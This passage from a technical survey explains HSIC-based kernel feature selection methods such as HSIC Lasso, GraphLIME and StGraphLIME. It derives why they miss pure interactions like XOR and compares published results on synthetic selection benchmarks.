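$$\bar K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.47 & -0.08 & -0.39 \\ -0.08 & 0.16 & -0.08 \\ -0.39 & -0.08 & 0.47 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & -0.17 & 0.09 \\ -0.17 & 0.35 & -0.17 \\ 0.09 & -0.17 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

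The products of matching entries add up to 0.12, so HSIC registers a dependence that correlation misses.

### The HSIC Lasso objective

HSIC Lasso comes from Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2014. An earlier kernel version of the Lasso compared samples on all their features at once. That approach has one weight per sample, so setting weights to zero removes samples, not features. HSIC Lasso instead computes a separate Gram matrix for each feature and approximates the output's Gram matrix by a weighted sum of them:

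$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d \,\ge\, 0} \;\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \alpha_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d} \alpha_k$$

Here $\bar K^{(k)}$ is the centred Gram matrix of feature $k$, $\bar L$ is that of the output, and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The method selects the features with positive weights. The weights are constrained to be non-negative because a negative weight would mean that similarity in a feature counts against similarity in the output, which would be hard to interpret.

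Multiplying out the square gives, with $u_k$ for the values of feature $k$,

$$\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{HSIC}(y,y) - \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\mathrm{HSIC}(u_k,y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l} \alpha_k\alpha_l\,\mathrm{HSIC}(u_k,u_l) + \lambda\sum_k \alpha_k$$

The term containing only $y$ is constant. The next sum favours relevant features, since raising the weight of a feature that depends strongly on the output lowers the objective. The double sum penalises redundancy, because it grows when two features that depend on each other both have large weights.

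A small example shows how HSIC Lasso trades off relevance and redundancy. Suppose HSIC is scaled so that every variable scores 1 with itself, $\lambda = 0.1$, and two features have relevances of 0.5 and 0.4. If the features are independent, they get weights of 0.4 and 0.3. If their HSIC with each other is 0.9, the weaker feature's relevance falls to 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04 once the stronger one is in the model with a weight of 0.4. This is below $\lambda$, so the weaker feature is not selected.

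The penalty does not remove every duplicate. If both features in the example had a relevance of 0.5, both would be selected, with weights of 0.21 each. The sample output on PyPI's *pyHSICLasso* page, which documents a Python package by two of the method's developers, also contains near-duplicates. Its five selected features include two pairs with relatedness scores of 0.979 and 0.984.

### Kernel width and computing cost

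Yamada and colleagues rescale each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and use a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The width made little difference to classification accuracy on their real datasets, but extreme widths would matter. As the kernel gets very wide, the centred Gram matrix approaches the table of products $(x_i - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)$, up to a constant, so HSIC turns into a squared covariance and the method becomes linear. With a very narrow kernel, each point is similar only to itself, so all continuous features have almost the same Gram matrix.

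The output kernel had a clearer effect. For class labels, Yamada and colleagues got much better results with a delta kernel, which is zero for samples of different classes, than with a Gaussian kernel.

Computationally, HSIC Lasso is an ordinary Lasso with one row for every pair of samples. A direct implementation stores $n^2d$ numbers. With 1,000 samples and 10,000 features, that is ten billion, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Because the Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two values, Yamada and colleagues precompute it for 4,096 differences and look up values as needed. Memory then grows with $nd$ instead of $n^2d$.

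A version called LAND handles much larger datasets. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data*, approximate each Gram matrix by comparing the samples with only 10 or 20 reference points, and spread the work over a cluster. They used LAND to select features that distinguish enzymes from other proteins, in a dataset of 15,328 protein structures and 1,062,420 features. The approximation cut the memory requirement from about 1.5 petabytes to one terabyte, and selecting 100 features took about three hours.

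The same paper compares LAND with linear selection on real data, where the true features are unknown. On the enzyme task, two runs of the plain Lasso kept 1,665 and 7,675 features on average, but classifiers trained on them scored lower than classifiers trained on at most 100 of LAND's features. On a dataset of mutations in the p53 protein, the plain Lasso did about as well as LAND, so how much a kernel method helps depends on the data.

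### Two tests with known true features

Yamada and colleagues also tested HSIC Lasso on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. All features were independent standard normal variables, and $E$ was standard normal noise. One model is additive, with four true features among 256:

$$Y = -2\sin(2X_1) + X_2^2 + X_3 + \exp(-X_4) + E$$

The other contains an interaction, with three true features among 1,000:

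$$Y = X_1\exp(2X_2) + X_3^2 + E$$

Each method was given the number of true features and scored on the share of them it found, over 30 runs at each sample size. HSIC Lasso selected good features in both models. SpAM, which fits a sum of curved single-feature functions, did very well on the additive model but poorly on the other.

The tests did not include the plain Lasso. With unlimited data, a linear fit to the additive model would have slopes of −0.54 on $X_1$, 1 on $X_3$ and −1.65 on $X_4$, but zero on $X_2$, so it would miss one of the four features.

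The interaction model is harder for a linear rule, but its interaction is not pure. Each true feature on its own carries information about the output:

| Feature | Average output given the feature | Slope in a linear fit | What else the feature reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $7.39X_1 + 1$ | 7.39 | The spread of the output grows with the size of $X_1$ |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | The variance of the output is $\exp(4X_2) + 3$ |
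| $X_3$ | $X_3^2$ | 0 | Nothing further |

$X_2$ has no main effect, because $X_1$ is positive as often as it is negative, so $X_1\exp(2X_2)$ averages zero whatever the value of $X_2$. But the standard deviation of the output rises from 1.7 when $X_2 = -1$ to 7.6 when $X_2 = 1$. HSIC can detect this change in spread because it compares whole distributions, while a method that models only the average output would miss it.

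This also helps to explain SpAM's poor result. In this model, even the best sum of single-feature functions accounts for only about 2% of the output's variance. The test is good evidence that HSIC Lasso can find a feature with no main effect, but it doesn't show that the method can find features that carry no information on their own.

### Why HSIC Lasso selects nothing for XOR

Let A and B be fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let the output $Y$ be +1 when they differ and −1 when they match, so that $Y = -AB$. A Gaussian kernel on A takes only two values, 1 for equal coins and some smaller number $q$ for different ones. After centring, the Gram matrix of A has the entries $c\,a_ia_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of A in sample $i$ and $c = (1-q)/2$. The matrices of B and $Y$ have the same form. Over the four equally likely combinations,

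$$\mathrm{HSIC}(A,Y) = c^2\Big(\sum_i a_iy_i\Big)^2 = c^2\Big(-\sum_i a_i^2b_i\Big)^2 = c^2\Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)^2 = 0$$

By symmetry, $\mathrm{HSIC}(B,Y)$ is also zero. The relevance terms therefore drop out of the expanded objective. Apart from the constant, this leaves

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\bar K^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k\alpha_k$$

Neither part can be negative, and both are zero when all the weights are zero, so HSIC Lasso selects no features for any value of $\lambda$.

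HSIC is zero for every kernel because A and $Y$ are independent, so changing the kernel doesn't help. HSIC Lasso fails the same way on the earlier model that compares each of two independent columns with its median. A joint kernel on both features avoids the problem.

In a finite sample, the estimated relevance of every feature is slightly above zero. The user tells the Python package how many features to select, so it will usually return some. But A is no more likely to be selected than a coin the model never uses. If the data contain ten fair coins and the user asks for two, the chance of getting exactly the two XOR features is about 1 in 45.

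The derivation also matters for other local surrogates, many of which use on/off features. Any function of a single two-valued feature is linear, because a straight line can pass through any two points, so a kernel on that feature adds nothing. If the output also has only two values, normalised HSIC equals the squared correlation. Under balanced sampling, each feature of AND scores 0.33 and each feature of XOR scores 0, and a linear fit would rank them the same way.

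For on/off features, HSIC has an advantage over a linear fit only when the output takes more than two values. In the earlier sentiment model, where "not" reverses the effect of "good", a linear fit to balanced samples gives "good" zero weight. The output still depends on "good", because it is always 0 without the word and always 1 or −1 with it. With Gaussian kernels of width 1 on standardised values, the normalised HSIC is 0.62 for "good" and 0.39 for "not", so HSIC Lasso ranks "good" first.

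The redundancy term has no effect in this example because the two words vary independently. In the LAND paper, Yamada and colleagues prove more generally that if all the features are independent, HSIC Lasso picks the same features as a ranking by normalised HSIC. LIME switches features on and off independently, so running HSIC Lasso on LIME's samples would amount to scoring each feature separately.

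### Testing whether a selected feature is real

The feature that scores highest among hundreds may do so by chance, and an ordinary significance test on the same data will overstate the evidence for it. Post-selection inference corrects for this by comparing the score with what chance would produce, given that the method selected the feature. Freidling and colleagues developed such a test for HSIC Lasso. They estimate HSIC in a way that makes the scores approximately normal, for example by averaging over blocks of ten samples. A Lasso selects a given set of features exactly when the scores satisfy certain linear inequalities, so the correct reference distribution is a normal distribution truncated at computable points.

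In simulations with 400 to 1,600 samples, the test wrongly declared irrelevant features significant about 5% of the time, as intended. One simulated model was a sum of five products, $X_1X_6 + \dots + X_5X_{10}$, plus noise. These products have no main effects, but they are not pure interactions because $X_1$ affects the spread of the output. The experiment on this model measured only false positives, so it doesn't show how often HSIC Lasso found the ten true features.

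Freidling and colleagues measured the tests' power to detect a true feature on other models. When the output was a linear function of the features, a test built on the ordinary Lasso detected weak effects clearly better than the kernel tests. When one feature entered as $\theta(X_1 - X_1^3)$, they report that the linear test had no power, while the kernel tests had some. The linear test's lack of power is puzzling, because the least-squares slope on $X_1$ in this model is $-2\theta$, so a zero slope cannot explain it.

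The test can also separate a feature's own relevance from what it adds to the other selected features. In data on 1,078 blood cells, HSIC Lasso selected 13 genes to distinguish ten cell types. All 13 were significant on their own, but two, FTL and ACTB, had p-values of about 0.97 and 0.96 after adjustment for the other selected genes.

Such a test cannot detect an XOR feature, because the null hypothesis is that the feature's HSIC with the output is zero, which is true for XOR.

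### How GraphLIME explains a prediction

GraphLIME applies HSIC Lasso to graph neural networks. These models make predictions about the items in a network, called nodes, by combining each node's features with those of the nodes it is linked to. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, explain the prediction for one node in four steps:

1. Collect the nodes within $N$ links of the explained node. The experiments use two links.
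2. Run the graph network on each of these nodes and record its predictions.
3. Run HSIC Lasso with the nodes' features as inputs and the predictions as the output, using Gaussian kernels for both and normalising each Gram matrix.
4. Report the $K$ features with the largest weights.

GraphLIME's samples are real nodes, whereas LIME creates its samples by perturbing the input. Using real nodes keeps the samples realistic, but GraphLIME cannot select a feature that has the same value at every neighbour, even if the prediction depends on it, because that feature's centred Gram matrix is zero. A feature can also get a high weight because it happens to vary with the predictions among the neighbours, even if the network does not use it.

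Neighbourhoods can also be small. Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on two citation networks, Cora and PubMed. Cora has 2,708 machine learning papers with 1,433 word features, and PubMed has 19,717 papers on diabetes with 500 word features. A paper in Cora has four links on average, so many explanations probably use a few dozen samples or fewer.

### The noise test

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the explanations avoid useless features. They added ten random features to every node and trained two kinds of graph network, GraphSAGE and GAT, to more than 80% accuracy. They then explained 200 predictions and counted the random features in each explanation. GraphLIME's explanations contained almost none, as did those of GNNExplainer, which searches for the part of the graph and the features that share the most information with the prediction. LIME's explanations mostly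 contained one to four, about as many as a random choice of features.

Those counts imply that the explanations were long, because a random sample from Cora's 1,443 features would need 144 features to include one noise feature on average.

A linear surrogate can pass a similar test. In *GraphSVX* (2021), Alexandre Duval and Fragkiskos Malliaros extend Kernel SHAP to graphs, fitting a weighted linear regression to samples in which they mask features and nodes. They added 20% more features as noise (287 on Cora and 100 on PubMed) and explained 50 predictions. GraphSVX selected close to zero noise features, in general fewer than the other methods, which included GraphLIME and LIME. This may be partly due to a filter that discards any feature whose value at the explained node is close to the average. On Cora, where most words are absent from most papers, such a filter removes most noise features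 before the regression. Still, the result makes it unlikely that LIME failed the original test simply because its surrogate was linear.

### The trust test

Another experiment tested whether explanations help a user decide which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues marked a random 30% of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing all of these features changed it. A simulated user then had to identify the untrustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. For LIME and GraphLIME, the user distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features in its explanation changed the prediction of a linear approximation. The scores are F-measures in percent, averaged over 100 rounds.

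| Dataset and network | LIME, K = 10 | GraphLIME, K = 10 | LIME, K = 20 | GraphLIME, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 89.3 | 95.3 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| Cora, GAT | 91.3 | 96.1 | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 83.6 | 92.5 | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| PubMed, GAT | 79.1 | 92.1 | 70.3 | 92.0 |

GraphLIME scored 5 to 22 points higher in every setting. GNNExplainer scored between 71 and 80 at K = 10, but its scores are not directly comparable because the simulated user applied a stricter rule to it, distrusting a prediction if even one untrustworthy feature appeared in the explanation. A random list of ten features would pass that rule only 3% of the time.

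In a third experiment, the simulated user had to pick the better of two networks by choosing the one whose explanations contained fewer noise features. The user chose correctly more often with GraphLIME than with LIME or GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than chance.

### Sampling or surrogate

Huang and colleagues attribute GraphLIME's advantage partly to its nonlinear surrogate, but their experiments cannot separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the sampling. LIME perturbed the explained node's features and fitted a Lasso, while GraphLIME used neighbouring nodes and fitted HSIC Lasso. A graph network's output also depends on the node's neighbours, so perturbing only the node's own features may barely change the output, leaving little variation for LIME's Lasso to fit. Fitting the plain Lasso to GraphLIME's neighbours, or HSIC Lasso to LIME's samples, would have shown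 which difference mattered.

Curved effects are also a doubtful explanation for the gain on Cora, because each feature records whether a word is present. The kernel on the features therefore adds nothing to a linear method, and any benefit from kernels must come from the kernel on the predictions.

The experiments also provide little evidence about interactions. The noise test measures only whether an explanation avoids useless features, and the trust test depends on randomly marked words. Neither test includes a group of features that matter only in combination. For the reason derived above, GraphLIME's feature-wise kernels would make it fail on a planted XOR of two independent, balanced features.

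### Independent evaluations of GraphLIME

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) compared seven explainers and two random baselines on nine datasets in *Probing GNN Explainers*. To measure unfaithfulness, they kept only the top 25% of features or links in an explanation and recorded how much the network's predictions changed, both for the explained node and for slightly altered copies of it. To measure instability, they compared a node's explanation with that of an altered copy. Lower is better on both scores. The table gives some results for Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, and for a network of 30,000 credit card customers.

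| Method | Unfaithfulness, papers | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, papers | Instability, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.529 | 0.098 | 0.375 | 0.426 |
| Random links | 0.431 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| GraphMASK | 0.586 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| GraphLIME | 0.260 | 0.038 | 0.374 | 0.225 |

GraphLIME had the lowest unfaithfulness of the nine methods on the paper network, but a random set of links did better on the credit network. GraphLIME selects features, so random features are the fairer baseline, and it clearly beat them on both networks. But its explanations of the paper network were about as unstable as random ones. The study did not include LIME or any other linear surrogate, so it provides no evidence on whether the kernel helped.

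Agarwal and colleagues also derive an upper bound on GraphLIME's instability. The proof inverts the Gram matrix of a single feature. An on/off feature's Gram matrix has a rank of at most two, so it cannot be inverted when there are more than two samples, and the bound does not cover data such as Cora.

Many evaluations of graph explainers focus on links and subgraphs, where GraphLIME is at a disadvantage. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) leaves it out of the comparison because it cannot assign importance to links. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) includes it as a baseline and reports 20 fidelity scores for it, ten for each of two kinds of network. The scores range from −10.8% to 47.3%, and eight are negative. Fidelity in this literature is usually the drop in the predicted score after removing the features or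 nodes in the explanation, so a negative value would mean that removing them made the network more confident.

### Selecting nodes and links with StGraphLIME

*Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (Toyokuni and Yamada, 2023) extends GraphLIME to explain which nodes or links matter. Its method, StGraphLIME, returns to LIME's approach of perturbing the input. It deletes random nodes from a graph, codes each node as present or absent, and runs HSIC Lasso on the network's predictions for about 200 perturbed graphs. Variants of the penalty favour selecting whole groups of nodes or giving linked nodes similar weights.

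One of the StGraphLIME tests does build in an interaction between features. Each graph consists of two connected rings of nodes, and a ring may have a hub node joined to all its other nodes. The label is positive if at least one ring has a hub, so it is the OR of two features. For graphs with two hubs, the basic version of StGraphLIME ranked both hubs in the top two 81% of the time. The graph explainers GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX never did. SubgraphX usually ranked one hub in the top two, but it always returns a connected set of nodes, and the hubs are not directly linked.

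OR is a relatively easy interaction because each feature has a main effect. But in the largest graphs, which have 32 nodes, deleting four nodes at random removes both hubs in only about two of 200 samples, so finding the hubs reliably is still an achievement. However, the test had no linear baseline, and with present/absent features a linear fit to the same samples might have done as well.

On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, StGraphLIME had higher fidelity than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but lower than SubgraphX. Toyokuni and Yamada point out that deleting nodes can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, so they perturbed the molecules' node features instead.

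They also estimate that, if the prediction depends on an unknown set of nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes, removing all selection bias would take on the order of $2^n$ perturbed graphs. Even that many would not be enough for an XOR of two nodes if each were present half the time, because StGraphLIME computes a separate Gram matrix for each node, so both relevance terms would be zero.

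## A test with known answers: eleven selection methods on XOR, AND-OR and a curved function

A joint kernel can find the two features of an XOR, which kernels on single features miss. But the right group is hard to find, since even ten features form 1,023 possible groups. Jitkrittum, Hachiya and Sugiyama (2012), in *Feature Selection via ℓ1-Penalized Squared-Loss Mutual Information*, compared eleven combinations of score and search on three small datasets with known true features. Formulas generate the outputs, so the comparison tests how well the methods select features from data, not how well they explain a trained model.

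### The datasets and the scores

Each dataset has ten features and 400 samples, and the researchers repeated each test 50 times on fresh samples.

- XOR: $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2$. The first five features are fair coins, and the other five equal 1 with probability 0.75.
- AND-OR: $Y = (X_1 \wedge X_2) \vee (X_3 \wedge X_4)$. The first seven features are fair coins. The last three are noisy copies of the output, each with a 20% chance of being wrong.
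- Curved function: $Y = \dfrac{X_1^2 + X_2}{0.5 + (X_2 + 1.5)^2} + 0.1\,\varepsilon$. The first eight features and the noise $\varepsilon$ are standard normal. $X_9$ is half of $X_1$ plus uniform noise between −1 and 1, and $X_{10}$ is the same for $X_2$.

Several of the methods use a joint score, which measures how strongly a whole group of features depends on the output. The two joint scores are HSIC with a joint Gaussian kernel and LSMI, which estimates squared-loss mutual information. Squared-loss mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of features and output departs from independence. It is 0 when they are independent and at most 0.5 when the output has two values.

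A joint score can guide three kinds of search. Forward search starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises the score most. Backward search starts with all the features and keeps removing the one that matters least to the score. An L1-limited search multiplies each feature by a weight and chooses the weights that maximise the score, with a cap on their sum.

mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance) and QPFS (quadratic programming feature selection) favour features that depend on the output but not on each other. Relief compares each sample with its nearest neighbours. The table gives average F-measures.

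| Method | Score | Search | XOR | AND-OR | Curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Correlation | Ranks single features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| QPFS | Correlation | Relevance against redundancy | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Lasso | Linear fit | Weights all features | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| mRMR | Mutual information | Relevance against redundancy | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Forward HSIC | Joint HSIC | Adds one at a time | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
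| Forward LSMI | Joint LSMI | Adds one at a time | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Backward HSIC | Joint HSIC | Removes one at a time | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Backward LSMI | Joint LSMI | Removes one at a time | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| L1-limited HSIC | Joint HSIC | Weights all features | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| L1-limited LSMI | Joint LSMI | Weights all features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relief | Distances | Compares neighbours | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

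Each method selects as many features as there are true features, so the F-measure is the share of true features found. Picking at random would score 0.2 on XOR and the curved function, and 0.4 on AND-OR.

### XOR: singly, one at a time or together

Correlation, QPFS, the Lasso and mRMR did little better than guessing on XOR. Correlation, QPFS and mRMR measure each feature's individual link with the output, and neither true feature has one. The Lasso fits all ten features together, but both true features still have a slope of zero.

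The mRMR result shows that a nonlinear score is not enough. The method uses mutual information, which can detect any kind of dependence, and it was perfect on the curved function, but it measures each feature's relevance separately. HSIC Lasso, which was not in the test, has the same limitation.

To see why a joint kernel works, code the coins and the output as +1 and −1, so that $Y = -X_1X_2$. Let $q$ be the Gaussian kernel's value for two different coins, and write $m = (1+q)/2$ and $c = (1-q)/2$. The kernel on one coin is then $m + c\,x x'$, and the joint kernel on two coins is the product

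$$(m + c\,x_1x_1')(m + c\,x_2x_2') = m^2 + mc\,(x_1x_1' + x_2x_2') + c^2\,x_1x_2\,x_1'x_2'$$

The last term equals $c^2yy'$, so it is large exactly when the two outputs match. With a linear kernel on the output, the joint HSIC of the pair is $c^2$, while each coin alone scores zero. Adding an irrelevant fair coin to the group multiplies the score by $m$, which is less than 1.

This explains why backward search succeeds. If $q = 0.61$, then $m = 0.80$, so removing an irrelevant fair coin from the full set raises the score by a quarter, while removing a true feature reduces it to zero. The search therefore discards the irrelevant features first.

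Forward search has nothing to guide its first choice, because every feature scores zero on its own. If it happens to pick a true feature, the second step finds the partner. Consistent with this, forward HSIC averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which is only possible if nearly every run found both features or neither. But a random first choice would hit a true feature only one time in five, which is lower than the observed success rate of about a half. Jitkrittum and colleagues do not explain the difference.

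LIME's own forward selection would not benefit from a lucky first pick, because it scores each group with a linear fit.

Backward search needs much more computation than forward search. Choosing 10 features from 1,000 takes about 500,000 evaluations of the score with backward search and about 10,000 with forward search.

### Why Relief finds pairs but not larger groups

Relief finds the XOR features without scoring groups of features. For each sample, it finds the nearest neighbour of the same class and the nearest of the other class. A feature gains weight if its value differs between the sample and the other-class neighbour, and loses weight if its value differs between the sample and the same-class neighbour.

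In XOR, two samples of different classes differ in exactly one of the two true features, and two samples of the same class differ in both or neither. Over all pairs of samples, each true feature therefore differs as often within a class as between classes. But the nearest sample of the same class usually differs in neither, since differing in both would put it further away. As a result, the true features gain more weight than they lose.

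For an XOR of $k$ features, the gain is roughly $(1-2p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is now the chance that a feature differs between neighbours. The slope of parity in a linear fit has the same expression, and the gain shrinks for the same reason. With 100 fair coins and 1,600 samples, even a sample's nearest neighbour differs from it in about a third of the features. The gain is then about 0.3 for two features, 0.1 for three and 0.01 for five.

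Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, tested twelve variants of Relief on simulated genetic data, including XORs of two to five features among 100, with 1,600 samples. Almost all ranked the features of a two-way XOR first every time. On the three-way XOR, the variants that use few neighbours did best, and none reliably found a four-way or five-way XOR.

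Some variants also use distant samples, with the sign of the update reversed. Kazemi-Nia and colleagues found that these variants did better on two-way interactions but failed on the three-way XOR and were much worse at finding single-feature effects. The expression above accounts for all three results. For distant samples $p$ is above one half, so $1-2p$ is negative. This makes the gain negative with two features, and reversing it adds to the signal from near neighbours. With one or three features the gain stays positive, so reversing it cancels that signal.

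Across 44 simulated settings with two-way interactions, the best variant gave the true features a mean rank of 9.9 on a scale of 100, with a median of 2. Ranking by mutual information gave a mean rank of 49.6, close to the 51.2 from a random order.

### AND-OR: noisy copies of the output

On AND-OR, five methods scored exactly 0.25 in every run, which is worse than picking at random. They selected the three noisy copies, which left room for only one true feature. Each copy has a correlation of 0.60 with the output, compared with 0.38 for each true feature. But together the four true features determine the output completely, while a majority vote of the three copies is right only 90% of the time.

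L1-limited LSMI was the only method to find all four true features every time. Jitkrittum and colleagues calculated LSMI for every group of four features drawn from the true ones and the copies. The true group scored 0.496, almost the maximum of 0.5, and the next-best group scored 0.392. Forward LSMI used the same score to choose features but reached only 0.57 on the test, because a copy is the best first choice and forward search cannot remove a feature once it has added it. Backward LSMI sometimes removed a true feature early, while all the copies were still present.

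Joint HSIC fails here because of the score itself, regardless of the search method. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the group of three copies and one true feature has a joint HSIC 1.8 times that of the four true features, and it scores higher at every other width too. Kernel width is therefore not the cause in this case, although Jitkrittum and colleagues suspect it may explain the erratic results of the HSIC methods. Strong single-feature effects raise HSIC much more than a combination of features that determines the output.

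### The curved function

In the curved function, $X_1$ enters only as a square, so its slope in a linear fit is zero. A linear method can find $X_2$, but it then has little basis for choosing $X_1$ over $X_{10}$, a noisy variable related to $X_2$. This explains why correlation, QPFS and the Lasso scored between 0.57 and 0.66, not much above the 0.5 that a method scores for finding one of the two features.

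L1-limited HSIC scored only 0.64, although forward and backward HSIC both reached 0.95. The kernel width is a plausible cause, because the researchers set it to the median distance between samples, which changes as the weights change. Cross-validation can choose the kernel width for LSMI, but HSIC has no comparable criterion.

### What carries over to local surrogates

The XOR result applies quite directly to LIME on images, which also selects from balanced on/off features. Replacing LIME's linear selection step with one that selects features jointly should therefore make a pure interaction between two patches detectable. The search would be harder, though, because an image can have 100 patches instead of ten features.

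The AND-OR trap can affect surrogates fitted to existing data, such as GraphLIME, but not LIME. LIME switches features independently, so a feature that the model ignores cannot become a copy of the output.

The test also gave every method the right number of features. Someone explaining a real model has to guess $K$.

### A needed feature that joint HSIC leaves out

You can avoid guessing $K$ by choosing the group of features with the highest joint HSIC, whatever its size. Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, prove that this method can leave out a feature needed to predict the output, even with unlimited data and a perfect search.

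Their counterexample has an output $Y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features that are noisy readings of it. Given $Y$, the readings are independent, and

$$P(X_j = \pm 1 \mid Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 \pm \Delta_j Y)$$

Suppose $\Delta_1 = 0.8$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, so the first reading is right 90% of the time and the second 80%. Given $X_1$ alone, the output that $X_1$ indicates always has a probability of 90%. Given both features, that probability is 97% when the readings agree and 69% when they disagree. An accurate probability therefore needs both features.

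In the notation above, the joint HSIC of $X_1$ alone is $c\,\Delta_1^2$, and that of the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ is $mc\,(\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2)$. Including $X_2$ adds its own signal but also multiplies the signal of $X_1$ by $m$. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$, $m$ is 0.51 and $c$ is 0.49, so $X_1$ alone scores 0.31 and the pair scores 0.25. At this kernel width, HSIC drops the second feature whenever $\Delta_2$ is more than about 2% smaller than $\Delta_1$.

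A wider kernel would keep both features in this example. But Liu and Ruan show that for every kernel in a broad class, including the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, some distribution causes the same failure. They prove the same for searches that give features continuous weights under a norm limit, such as L1-limited HSIC.

Fixing the number of features at two would solve the problem here, but not if the data contained a duplicate of $X_1$. The two copies would score 0.32, so HSIC would select them instead of the informative pair.

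The missing feature predicts the output fairly well on its own, so it is not part of a pure interaction. Discarding weaker signals is therefore a separate weakness from failing to detect pure interactions. Liu and Ruan state that their counterexamples do not extend to HSIC Lasso, because it is a penalised regression and does not maximise the HSIC of a group. In the example, HSIC Lasso with normalised kernels and a very small penalty keeps both features, with weights of 0.59 and 0.22.

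### Minimising what remains unexplained

A different approach is to choose the features that leave the least dependence between the output and everything else. Chen, Wainwright and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization*, developed a method of this kind. For a numerical output, their criterion for a group of features $T$ is the smallest squared error that a kernel regression on those features can reach:

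$$Q(T) = \min_f \; \mathrm{E}\big[(Y - f(X_T))^2\big]$$

With a sufficiently rich kernel, this is the variance of the output that remains once the features in $T$ are known. Adding a feature to $T$ never increases it. The table compares it with joint HSIC on the examples so far, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for XOR and AND-OR.

| Problem | Features kept | Joint HSIC | Output variance left |
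|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | One true feature | 0 | 100% |
| XOR | Both true features | 0.04 | 0% |
| AND-OR | Three copies, one true feature | 0.12 | 31% |
| AND-OR | Four true features | 0.07 | 0% |
| Two noisy readings | The better reading | 0.31 | 36% |
| Two noisy readings | Both readings | 0.25 | 30% |

HSIC favours the wrong group in the last two problems, while the remaining variance favours the right one in all three.

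Chen and colleagues prove that $Q(T)$ equals the value for the full set of features only if the other features add nothing to the prediction once $T$ is known. For classification and for the full distribution of the output, this means that the output is conditionally independent of the other features given $T$. With a linear kernel on a numerical output, the squared error concerns only the average output. They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the group with the best estimated value almost certainly also has the best true value.

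The guarantee applies to the best group of features, but finding that group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Chen and colleagues therefore give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, improve the weights by gradient descent, and keep the features with the largest weights. This may not find the best group.

Each step is also slow because it inverts a matrix with one row per sample. The number of operations per step grows with the cube of the number of samples, reaching about 125 billion for LIME's default of 5,000 samples. An approximation with 100 random features would cut this roughly fiftyfold.

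In one experiment, the class depended on three features together, but each was independent of it on its own. The researchers formed four classes by pairing opposite corners of a cube, then added noise to every point and included seven irrelevant features. Their method found the true features with fewer than 50 samples, while the other methods needed close to 100 or failed. The researchers report that BAHSIC, a backward search with HSIC, did not converge on the right features.

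Backward HSIC (BAHSIC) was perfect on the XOR test of Jitkrittum and colleagues, but that test had 400 samples without noise, and this one had at most 100 noisy samples. Its failure here is therefore evidence that it needs more data, not that it cannot detect interactions. On an additive function, the new method only matched the best of the other methods.

### Why the starting weights matter

Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, analyse what happens when a method of this kind learns its weights gradually. Their model multiplies each feature by a weight $\beta_j$ and fits a kernel regression to the result:

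$$\min_{\beta}\,\min_f\; \mathrm{E}\big[(Y - f(\beta_1X_1,\dots,\beta_dX_d))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|f\|^2$$

The last term penalises functions that are not smooth. If the relevant features are independent of the irrelevant ones and $\lambda$ is small enough, the best solution gives non-zero weights to exactly the relevant features, including those in pure interactions.

Gradient descent may never reach that solution. Ruan and colleagues show that when all the weights are zero, a feature without a main effect provides no first-order signal, so a small change in its weight does not improve the fit. The signal appears only once the features it interacts with have non-zero weights.

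In the XOR example, the signal is weak when the weights are near zero. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and coins coded 0 and 1, joint HSIC is approximately $w_1^2w_2^2/16$ for small weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If either weight is zero, changing the other has no effect on it. Joint HSIC is about 6,000 times smaller with both weights at 0.1 than with both at 1.

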